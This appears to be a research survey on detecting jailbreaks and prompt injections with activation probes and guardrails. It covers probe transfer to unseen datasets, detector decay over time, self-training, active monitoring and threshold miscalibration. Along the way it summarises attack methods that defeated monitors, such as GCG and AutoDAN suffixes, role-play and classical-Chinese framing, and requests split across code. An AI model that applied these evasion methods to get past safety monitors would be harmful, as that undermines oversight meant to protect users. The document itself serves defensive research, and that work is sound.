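The probes that Wang and colleagues tested in September 2025 did have to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, but the bread experiment showed that they had largely learned the phrasing of their training prompts. Each probe in the transfer test was trained on very narrow data, with one benign collection (Alpaca) and one malicious collection (either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions).

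Wang and colleagues summarize the fall in accuracy on new collections as 15 to 99 percentage points, but the largest losses were all on harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on harmless prompts from another collection, Dolly, fell by only 4 to 21 points. The probes tended to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

Phrasing may explain this. Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so a probe could separate them by classifying questions as malicious. Such a probe would classify most requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless because they are instructions.

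The team tried several changes to the probes, and none fixed the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench requests. Probes on models without safety training did about as well as those on the finished chat models. Larger models didn't reliably help. On Llama-3.1-70B, probes caught at most 17% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, compared with up to 42% on the 8-billion-parameter version.

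A classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. A high score on them therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues as the classifier. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

Other probes have done better than word matching, but with a similar weakness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly outperformed a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On a separate set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

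Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly, including the AdvBench and HarmBench requests that the probes had missed. The models could recognize the harm, so either the probes had learned the wrong pattern from narrow data, or the information becomes easy to read only when someone asks the model for it.

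### Leaving out a whole dataset

More varied training data might solve the first of these problems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material, such as emails, that a model processes for its user. The benign prompts range from ordinary questions to company emails.

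Fomin merged two similar datasets and then left out each of the resulting 17 in turn. For dataset $D_i$ in the full collection $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

Here $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$, and LODO stands for "leave one dataset out". The probes were linear and read a single token, usually the last one in the user's message.

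| Host model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with a dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes looked almost perfect in cross-validation, but their AUROC fell by roughly 8 to 17 points on datasets left out of training. The true losses could be larger, because Fomin chose the layer and token for each model by their average accuracy on the left-out datasets, which isn't possible for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

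Fomin's method of calculating AUROC may instead understate the probes' performance. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so AUROC can't be calculated for each of them separately. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 probes. If one probe's scores are higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe would rank harmful prompts above benign ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs, using a fixed threshold. All five designs failed on some datasets, with accuracy below 3% on one dataset. The paper attributes these failures to an extreme shift in the scale of the scores.

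#### New datasets and new techniques

A dataset left out of training may differ from the training data in topic, length, language and formatting as well as attack technique, so a probe can fail on it even when the technique is familiar. Testing on such a dataset is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a change in overall traffic, but a poor way to isolate the effect of a new jailbreak. Fomin also warns that the test understates the likely drop in performance in real use when the datasets come from similar methods, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector.

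To test broader changes, Fomin left out whole categories of prompts:

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the category left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in emails, code and tool output | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The large drop for plain harmful requests occurred because AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations, so training on either one had helped the probe recognize the other. The small drop for jailbreaks is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the category contained only two datasets and at least two others that include jailbreaks appear to have stayed in the training data.

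#### What shortcuts explain

A probe could do well in cross-validation by learning which dataset a prompt comes from. A classifier trained on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified the right dataset 89% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 6%.

To find out whether the malicious-prompt probes used such shortcuts, Fomin split the activations into many sparse features, each of which is active on relatively few prompts and ideally corresponds to one concept. Fomin then measured how much the probe's weight for each feature depended on any single dataset:

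$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out of training. If a weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.05, and the feature's apparent usefulness came mostly from that dataset. Fomin counted any feature with $r_j$ below 0.5 as a shortcut and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B.

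However, removing all 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The analysis shows that the probes use clues specific to certain datasets, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

In another experiment, removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21 points but lowered it by 34 points on a set of injections in tool output. Some of these directions therefore also seem to help identify attacks, which would explain why deleting them didn't improve average accuracy. Six other remedies, including reweighting the training data, raised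 accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) tested a way to improve detection with the same models. The method added a short suffix after the user's message, instructing the model to begin its response by stating whether the input was malicious or benign. A linear probe read the activation at the suffix's last token. The system then discarded the suffix, so it did not affect the reply to the user.

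The team left out one dataset at a time and compared the malicious prompts in nine datasets with the same pool of benign prompts. This avoids the problem of datasets that contain only one class. They tested trained probes and also the simplest kind of direction, a difference of means calculated without the missing source:

| Measure | Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
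| AUROC, difference of means | None | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, difference of means | Added | Little change | Little change | 0.93 |
| AUROC, trained probe | None | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, trained probe | Malicious or benign | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR, trained probe | None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR, trained probe | Malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

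On Llama and Qwen, a single direction transferred well to new sources even without a suffix, which supports the view that harmful prompts share a stable pattern in the activations. On Gemma, the directions from different sources were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding the suffix raised the similarity to 0.90 and the AUROC of the difference of means from 0.74 to about 0.93.

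The trained probe on Gemma already had an AUROC of 0.92 without the suffix. So the activations contained the information needed to recognize new sources, but subtracting the means did not isolate it.

The suffix's instruction mattered less than might be expected. A suffix that asked the model to sort inputs into classes called only "A" and "B" raised AUROC about as much as one that named the malicious and benign classes. On Gemma, any suffix aligned the directions, even an unrelated fact about the ocean. Much of the improvement on Gemma may therefore come from changing where the probe reads the activations.

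Naming the real classes helped more at a strict threshold. On Llama, the A/B suffix lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 8 points on average, while the suffix with the real classes raised it by about 20. David and Fomin treat these figures as rough because so few benign prompts determine the threshold. Detection also varied widely between datasets. With the real classes named, the probe on Llama caught 94% of AdvBench requests but only 43% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak.

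### Familiar framings with new goals

A jailbreak's goal can also be new while its framing stays the same. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this situation called FrameShield, which separates a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an exam, from its framing, such as a request to write a film scene.

The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts, either keeping the goal and changing the framing or keeping the framing and changing the goal. They used the rewritten prompts to train a small network that turns an activation into two vectors, one that is similar for prompts with the same goal and one that is similar for prompts with the same framing.

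FrameShield uses only the framing vector. It learns how this vector varies across about 1,200 benign prompts, then rescales a new prompt's vector into uncorrelated coordinates $z_k$, ordered by how much of the benign variation they account for. The score ignores the first $r$ coordinates, which together account for 80% of that variation:

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=r+1}^{d} z_k(x)^2$$

A prompt scores high if its framing differs from benign framings in ways that benign framings rarely differ from one another. FrameShield flags prompts that score above the 95th percentile.

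To test unfamiliar goals, Farzam and colleagues built the benign reference set from some categories of goal and tested on others, such as fraud or misinformation. They compared two versions across eight models. The version that reads the last layer was 58% to 82% accurate in the ordinary test and 67% to 79% accurate on new goals. Individual models ranged from losing 12 points of accuracy to gaining 11.

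The other version reads the layer that best separates 125 benign from 125 harmful calibration prompts. It was more accurate in the ordinary test, at 74% to 94%, but less stable on new goals. Accuracy fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B, though it rose by 6 or 7 points on three other models. Choosing a layer by how well it separates familiar prompts can evidently make a detector fit those prompts too closely.

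Farzam and colleagues take the small gaps for most models as evidence that FrameShield generalizes. However, the ordinary accuracy figures are the same as those for their whole benchmark, so the two tests may have differed in more than the goals. The experiment also shows little about new jailbreak techniques, because GPT-4.1 wrote the familiar and unfamiliar examples in similar styles. A detector that relies on framing could perform worst when attackers invent a new framing.

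### What decides whether a probe transfers

Wang and colleagues and Fomin both tested probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The detection rates were very different:

| Study | Training data | Token | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | Last of the prompt | 15% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | Last of the prompt | 42% | 29% |
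| Fomin | 16 other datasets | Last of the user's message | 91% | 43% |
| Fomin | 16 other datasets | Last of the template | 98% | 65% |

The training algorithms and samples also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of training data, but it does suggest that variety in that data matters a great deal. Part of Fomin's advantage came from training on similar datasets, since AdvBench was in the training data when HarmBench was left out, and vice versa.

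Adding new kinds of prompts to the training data helps more than adding prompts of the same kind. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites several studies in which probes stopped improving after a certain amount of data but still benefited from new kinds. Varied training data can also leave a detector too sensitive. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe trained on a large safety dataset, WildGuardMix, caught 79% to 99% of harmful prompts in three new datasets. But in the two that also contained harmless prompts, only 33% and 54% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

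Detection results also depend on the choice of benign examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on attacked conversations and matched clean versions. Median AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.99 in a standard test with less closely matched benign examples. Adding matched clean examples to the training data raised AUROC on the matched test to 0.98 for applications included in training.

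No read position worked best for every attack. Moving Fomin's probe from the end of the user's message to the end of the template raised detection of HarmBench requests from 43% to 65%, but lowered detection of one set of email injections from 71% to 29%. Accuracy also varied by layer, from 7% at layer 19 to 63% at the final layer on a mostly malicious set of injections in emails, code and tables.

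*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports scores near 1.0 at most layers on held-out training data, so scores on familiar data are a poor guide to the best layer. Mitra proposes comparing layers on attack templates left out of training. This is a sensible idea, and it doesn't depend on the results Mitra withdrew.

Detection of a left-out attack family can depend heavily on the host model. When the same set of tool-output injections was left out of training, Fomin's probe detected 99% of them on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Model size alone doesn't explain such differences, since average accuracy across left-out datasets with a final-layer probe was about 82% on both Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

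Transfer can look good or bad depending on the measure, even when the model, data and position are fixed. Without a suffix, David and Fomin's probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.92 for the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, which it had not trained on, but caught 18% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

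## Detection measured across calendar time

Leaving an attack family out of training shows how well a detector would handle that family if it were new, but not how soon new families appear or how much of the attack traffic they take over. Measuring that requires dated attacks, and most collections of jailbreaks have no dates. Piet and colleagues therefore built *JailbreaksOverTime*, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

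### Where the dates come from

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted them up or down. The Internet Archive had saved the vote counts 188 times between February 26 and December 27, 2023. The team dropped multi-turn exploits and those with no slot for a payload, which left 76 exploits.

Votes don't show how often attackers used an exploit, so the team had to simulate which exploits attackers would have chosen each day. It treated an exploit as new on the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and ignored everything before that day. It assumed that votes changed at a steady rate between snapshots.

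The simulation has two kinds of attacker. A novice picks an exploit with a probability proportional to its net votes, $v_i$. An experienced attacker follows trends and picks in proportion to how fast the votes are rising, $\dot v_i$. The team drew ten jailbreaks for every day, each equally likely to come from either kind of attacker, so the chance of drawing exploit $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, 0)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(\dot v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\dot v_j, 0)}$$

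Here is the calculation for a day with three imaginary exploits:

| Exploit | Net votes | New votes per day | Chosen by novices | Chosen by experienced attackers | Share of the day's jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old favorite | 300 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Established | 150 | 5 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Newcomer | 50 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

The newer exploit gets the largest share, but the previously popular one keeps 30% even though nobody votes for it anymore. Popular exploits from the first month can therefore stay in the test data for the rest of the year. With 76 exploits and 3,000 draws, each exploit appears about 40 times on average.

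The other 900 jailbreaks have real dates and come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts that *Do Anything Now* gathered from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable to use directly. Piet's team checked 2,674 distinct prompts and found that only 938 were universal jailbreaks, meaning exploits that work with any payload. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get one kind of explicit content.

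Most of the exploits had no payload, so the team gave each a different harmful request, chosen at random. This prevents a detector from succeeding by memorizing payloads, but it also means that the harmful goals don't shift over time, so any drift in the attacks comes from the exploits.

The benign prompts come from WildChat, a set of real conversations with a public chatbot, and cover the same months as the attacks. The team had a language model answer each prompt, then manually checked the 1,200 that drew harmful-looking answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

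### Nine months without retraining

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data to classify prompts as jailbreaks or benign, and did not update the detector after that. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Missed attacks increased 27-fold, but the detection rate was still 94.5% at the end. The performance of malware classifiers has fallen much further, although usually over longer periods.

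In the last month, raising the false positive rate to 1% lowered the miss rate from 5.5% to 2.5%. So more than half of the jailbreaks missed at the stricter threshold still scored above 99% of benign prompts.

These figures are less precise than they look. An average month has about 2,000 benign prompts, so a 0.1% false positive rate allows about two false alarms, and a couple of unusual benign prompts could shift the threshold substantially. Detection over the nine months averaged 95.8% across ten training runs, plus or minus two percentage points.

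The loss may also have come early, since the miss rate averaged 4.2% and a steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would have averaged about 2.9%. This comparison is rough because the last month's result comes from a single run.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The team then tried to keep the detector current through self-training, which needs no new human labels. Each week, the latest version labeled all the new prompts. The team added these prompts to the training data, treated the labels as correct, and trained a new version for the following week.

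Retraining the detector on its own labels raised average detection at a 0.1% false positive rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining on the true labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly jailbreaks change. If this week's exploits are small variations on last week's, the detector labels nearly all of them correctly and learns the variations before the next batch arrives.

The danger is that a detector also learns from its mistakes. If it labels a new exploit as benign, the next version trains on that label and becomes more likely to let the exploit through. Self-training did much worse when the detector started with only one week of human-labeled data, as these detection rates at a 0.3% false positive rate show:

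| Retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Updating the detector every two months worked almost as well as updating it more often when the updates used true labels, but it was no better than never updating when they used the detector's own labels.

To save computation, the team tried retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about, after a full month of initial training. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as for the detector that was never updated. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about.

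### A classifier on frozen activations

A fully fine-tuned detector can change how it represents a prompt, which a defense that reads a fixed model's activations can't do. One of the experiments comes closer to such a defense. The team froze Llama-3.2-3B and trained only a classification head, in effect a probe on its activations. The table compares it with two fully fine-tuned models at a 1% false positive rate:

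| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, true labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, frozen, with a trained head | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| TinyLlama, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The head updated with true labels missed only 0.1% of attacks, so the frozen model's activations contained enough information to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts throughout the nine months. The head that was never updated missed 3.6% because of how it used that information.

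Self-training clearly didn't give the head the benefit it gave the fully fine-tuned detector. It may have hurt the head, but the difference between 96.4% and 95.6% could easily be chance, since the team ran this experiment only once. A defense built on fixed activations may need human labels to stay current, even when attacks change slowly.

Piet and colleagues conclude that the smaller models and the head are less robust to drift, which is plausible, but their results don't establish it. The results are averaged over the whole period, so the head could have missed 3.6% of attacks from the start. Weekly retraining supplied many more examples as well as newer ones, and the larger number may account for some of the improvement.

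The result doesn't directly apply to a fixed refusal direction. The head was trained on labeled jailbreaks, so its weights reflect whatever the exploits of early 2023 had in common. A difference of means, as in RTV by Derya and Sunar, uses no jailbreak examples, so it can't overfit to old exploits or learn how exploits change the activations. It might have decayed less than the head but detected fewer attacks from the start.

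The head also takes its input from a model that only classifies prompts. A refusal direction, by contrast, comes from the host model, where a successful jailbreak may suppress the signal that the detector measures. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so its training data may have included these 2023 jailbreaks, which could make both Llama detectors look better than detectors built on a model from early 2023.

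### Two attacks absent from the traffic

The collection contains only jailbreaks written by people. To see what would happen with something really different, the team generated 24 suffixes with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, another automated method, and combined each with 50 harmful requests. They tested the self-trained detector and a second system, which they call active monitoring:

| Attack | Prompts | Drew a harmful answer | Caught by self-trained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
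|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 10% | 51% |

The last two columns count only the prompts that led to a harmful answer. The self-trained detector caught 12% of all GCG prompts and 9% of all AutoDAN prompts.

A detector that caught 99.7% of real exploits over ten months missed roughly nine in ten of these attacks. It was retrained frequently on recent traffic, but that traffic had never included anything like them. Piet and colleagues don't report AUROC for this test, so it is unclear whether the new attacks scored like benign prompts or just below the threshold.

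Active monitoring did better because it tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of how it looks. It starts with prompts whose answers an automatic moderation service has classified as harmful. A language model then separates the exploit in each prompt from the payload, which is the harmful request. The system replaces the payload with each of ten other requests, all for different types of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

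Counting types of harm avoids the common mistake of assuming that a prompt has disabled refusal because it draws many harmful answers. A long, violent story may draw a violent answer whatever request comes at the end, so ten requests would give ten harmful answers but only one type of harm. An exploit that disables refusal should produce many types.

On the main collection, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts, because it skips any prompt whose answer looks harmless. It missed some GCG and AutoDAN attacks because the language model couldn't separate the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish.

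Active monitoring works only after the model has written a harmful answer, so it can't replace a detector that blocks prompts. It also depends on the exploit working on Mistral. But it could find attacks to train a faster detector. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% drew harmful answers, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those.

### From attack families to overall detection

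The same detector can have a detection rate of 99.7% on one set of attacks and 12% on another, so its overall rate depends on the mix. Let $\pi_{f,t}$ be the share of attack traffic that belongs to family $f$ in period $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{TPR}_t = \sum_f \pi_{f,t}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{f,t}, \qquad \sum_f \pi_{f,t} = 1$$

A held-out-family test estimates $\mathrm{TPR}_{f,t}$ for a new family. Only dated traffic can supply the shares.

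Take the detector from the earlier numerical example, which caught 95% of known attacks and 53% of a new family. If the new family reaches 30% of attack traffic, overall detection is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 53% = 82.4%. Here are the results for other shares:

| New family's share of attacks | Overall detection rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 82.4% |
| 60% | 69.8% |

The detector and both attack families stay the same in every row. Overall detection falls only because attackers switch techniques, and it would recover if they switched back. This may be one reason malware classifiers sometimes recover for a year before getting worse again. Overall detection can also fall while each family's share of attacks stays constant, if the attacks within a family change.

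The formula also shows how much Piet and colleagues' results depend on excluding automated attacks. If just 5% of attacks had been GCG and the self-trained detector had caught 12% of those, its overall detection rate would have fallen from 99.7% to about 95%, as large a drop as nine months of drift caused in the detector without retraining.

An overall miss rate doesn't show which attacks a detector misses. The 5.5% miss rate at the end of 2023 could mean that the detector missed every attack using a few new exploits that made up about 5% of traffic, or that it missed 47% of attacks using exploits that made up 11%. The published results don't include detection rates for individual exploits, so they fit either explanation.

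### How far the 2023 results go

*JailbreaksOverTime* is good evidence that a fixed detector can get worse within months, even when attackers make no effort to evade it. The size of the decline is much less certain, because votes on one website determined most of the traffic shares. Real attackers may have dropped old exploits sooner than the simulated novices did, particularly once companies had trained their models to resist them. In that case, the real mix of attacks changed faster than the mix in the collection.

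The peak-day rule could have the opposite effect. An exploit that people were already using in March counts as new in June if its use peaked then. The rule keeps it out of the training data, even though a company watching its own traffic would have had examples from the start.

The choice of attacks probably makes the measured decline too small. The collection leaves out multi-turn attacks, exploits written for a single request, and all algorithm-generated attacks. The remaining prompts share a lot of wording, and many include the phrase "if you have understood" near the end. The results therefore measure how a popular style of jailbreak changed during its first year, more than what happens when one attack family replaces another.

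The study is also old for this field. It ends in December 2023, before most of the persuasion, code and multi-turn attacks appeared.

### Dated tests of representation-based defenses

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have fixed a representation-based defense at one date and measured its detection rate on attacks from later dates. *JailbreaksOverTime* remains the standard evidence for decay over time, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, from October 2026, still cites it for that purpose.

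The closest studies vary something other than the date of the attacks. Duan and Shire and Kim kept probes fixed while the host model changed. Tehabsim and colleagues compared detectors by attack family. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied classifiers on streams of prompts that switch partway through from benign to mostly harmful. The experiment tests whether a monitor detects the switch, not whether a classifier becomes less accurate over time.

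Google and Anthropic have deployed their probes to real users, but neither has published detection rates by month. Kramár and colleagues instead tested their probes on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 70% of jailbreaks made with publicly known methods. Their preferred probe, which uses the highest-scoring run of ten tokens, missed 2.4%.

Both probes read the same activations, and neither was trained on jailbreaks. So a detector can do well on unfamiliar attacks if its design suits them, which is evidence against the idea that every fixed probe must fail on new styles. But the better design helped little when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, of which the two probes missed 48% and 42%.

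Cunningham and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after comparison, though for classifiers that read text. Anthropic's earlier system held up well in its first public tests, but further testing found two kinds of attack that beat it. One scattered a harmful request across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. The other told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavorings. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. This shows that determined people can find new techniques against a fixed defense, but not how often ordinary attackers would use them.

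### The pace of new attacks in 2026

Researchers publish new jailbreaks at a steady rate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work from 2022 to August 2026, counts 116 distinct attacks, or about two a month. The count includes attacks on chat models and attacks on AI agents through their tools or stored information. Some of these attacks may never have appeared in real traffic.

The best evidence from a working product comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail, a separate language model that screens the text of conversations. Sangfor deployed a new version on March 30, 2026, and by June its staff had identified 15 kinds of threat that the guardrail handled badly enough to need an update (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). Before the company automated most of the work, its team could deal with only three or four kinds of threat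 a month.

The team published results for six of these threats. The table gives the F1 score of the March version, before any updates:

| Threat | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Role-play framing | Jailbreak technique | 0.84 |
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | Jailbreak technique | 0.73 |
| Mathematical and symbolic disguise | Jailbreak technique | 0.58 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harmful topic | 0.61 |
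| Help with gambling | Harmful topic | 0.52 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Harmful topic | 0.22 |

On six general safety benchmarks, the same version scored between 0.77 and 0.94. Ming and colleagues chose these threats because the guardrail had failed on them, so the gap is not by itself evidence of severe decay within three months. Scores on these threats show how badly a fixed guardrail can do on its blind spots, but they don't measure its performance on all the attacks of that spring.

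The scores also combine two kinds of failure, missed attacks and false alarms. On role-play, the guardrail caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of benign ones, so it was treating the framing itself as a sign of harm. On gambling, it caught only 43% of harmful prompts. A new style of prompt can therefore cause many false alarms instead of missed attacks, and a test that measures only the detection rate would not show them.

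Not all 15 threats were new jailbreak techniques. Role-play is among the oldest, and three of the six published cases are harmful topics that need no jailbreak. The count measures how quickly a company discovers gaps in its guardrail, which matters for maintaining it, but overstates how quickly attackers invent techniques.

Inventing jailbreaks for the best-defended systems has become harder in some areas. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the need for expert time.

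None of this provides the traffic shares needed for the formula. A company could estimate them by labeling a random sample of attacks from its own traffic each month, including attacks that its detector missed. Without such data, nobody outside these companies can tell whether a new technique typically reaches 1% of attacks in its first few months or 30%. The detection rate in the numerical example would fall by less than half a percentage point at 1% and by nearly 13 points at 30%.

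## How thresholds and reference data go out of date

A detector can start to fail even if attacks stay the same and its direction still separates them from ordinary prompts. Engineers set its threshold using benign prompts of one kind, from one period. If people later use the model for other things and their prompts score higher, the same threshold produces more false alarms. Some detectors score each prompt by comparing it with stored examples, so their results also depend on which examples the engineers chose.

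Tehabsim and colleagues measured both effects in November 2026. They write $s(x; R)$ for the score of prompt $x$ when the detector uses reference data $R$. Given a set $C$ of benign calibration prompts and a false positive budget $\alpha$, the threshold is a quantile of the benign scores:

$$\tau_\alpha(R, C) = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{\,s(x; R) : x \in C\,\}\big)$$

The realized false positive rate is the share of a different set $B$ of benign prompts that scores above this threshold, and the detection rate for an attack family $A$ is the corresponding share of its prompts:

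$$\mathrm{FPR}_B = \frac{|\{x \in B : s(x; R) > \tau_\alpha\}|}{|B|}, \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_A = \frac{|\{x \in A : s(x; R) > \tau_\alpha\}|}{|A|}$$

Changing $C$ moves only the threshold. Changing $R$ moves the scores of attacks and benign prompts alike, and therefore the threshold too.

### Thresholds set on the wrong benign prompts

The team tested four detectors that read a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's neighbors among stored examples at every layer, and HiddenDetect measures similarity to a refusal direction. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of stored safe and unsafe prompts. Gradients measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect its response. The fourth was a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 stored examples. For comparison, the team added windowed perplexity, which flags prompts containing stretches of improbable text.

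They set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), close to 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks contributed to it. The budget was 5%, so ten of the 200 prompts scored above the threshold. The team then applied the thresholds to 500 real prompts from ToxicChat, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, had collected from a public demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot. The realized false positive rates were mostly far above 5%:

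| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold set with only 200 calibration prompts can miss its 5% target by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a realized rate above about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 results were above that level. On prompts from WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target.

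The overlap between calibration and reference data explains part of the excess. Of MTK's 800 stored benign examples, 300 come from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts resemble them and so score low, which pulls the threshold down. The linear probe has the same problem because it was trained on the same examples. The overlap can't explain all of the excess, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity also went over budget and don't use Dolly as a reference.

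Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower false positive rate than the Dolly threshold, so the calibration set's small size wasn't the main cause either.

These results don't directly contradict the 5% false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for MTK. Their main evaluation also used benign prompts from ToxicChat, and they set the threshold on part of their validation data. Their released code omits the threshold-setting step, so Tehabsim and colleagues could only approximate it.

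A threshold can stop working simply because prompts get longer. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini flagged 1.1% of short, ordinary coding prompts at its chosen threshold, but 82% of similar prompts that the team had lengthened with extra code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. This probe added up the highest scores from 20 readings of the prompt, and a longer prompt offers more chances for a high score. The team's preferred probe flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones, so a detector's design can make its threshold much less sensitive to prompt length.

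### A million benign prompts

An engineer who sets MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate expects 50,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. At the rates measured on ToxicChat, the engineer would get 236,000 on Llama-2 and 116,000 on Llama-3.

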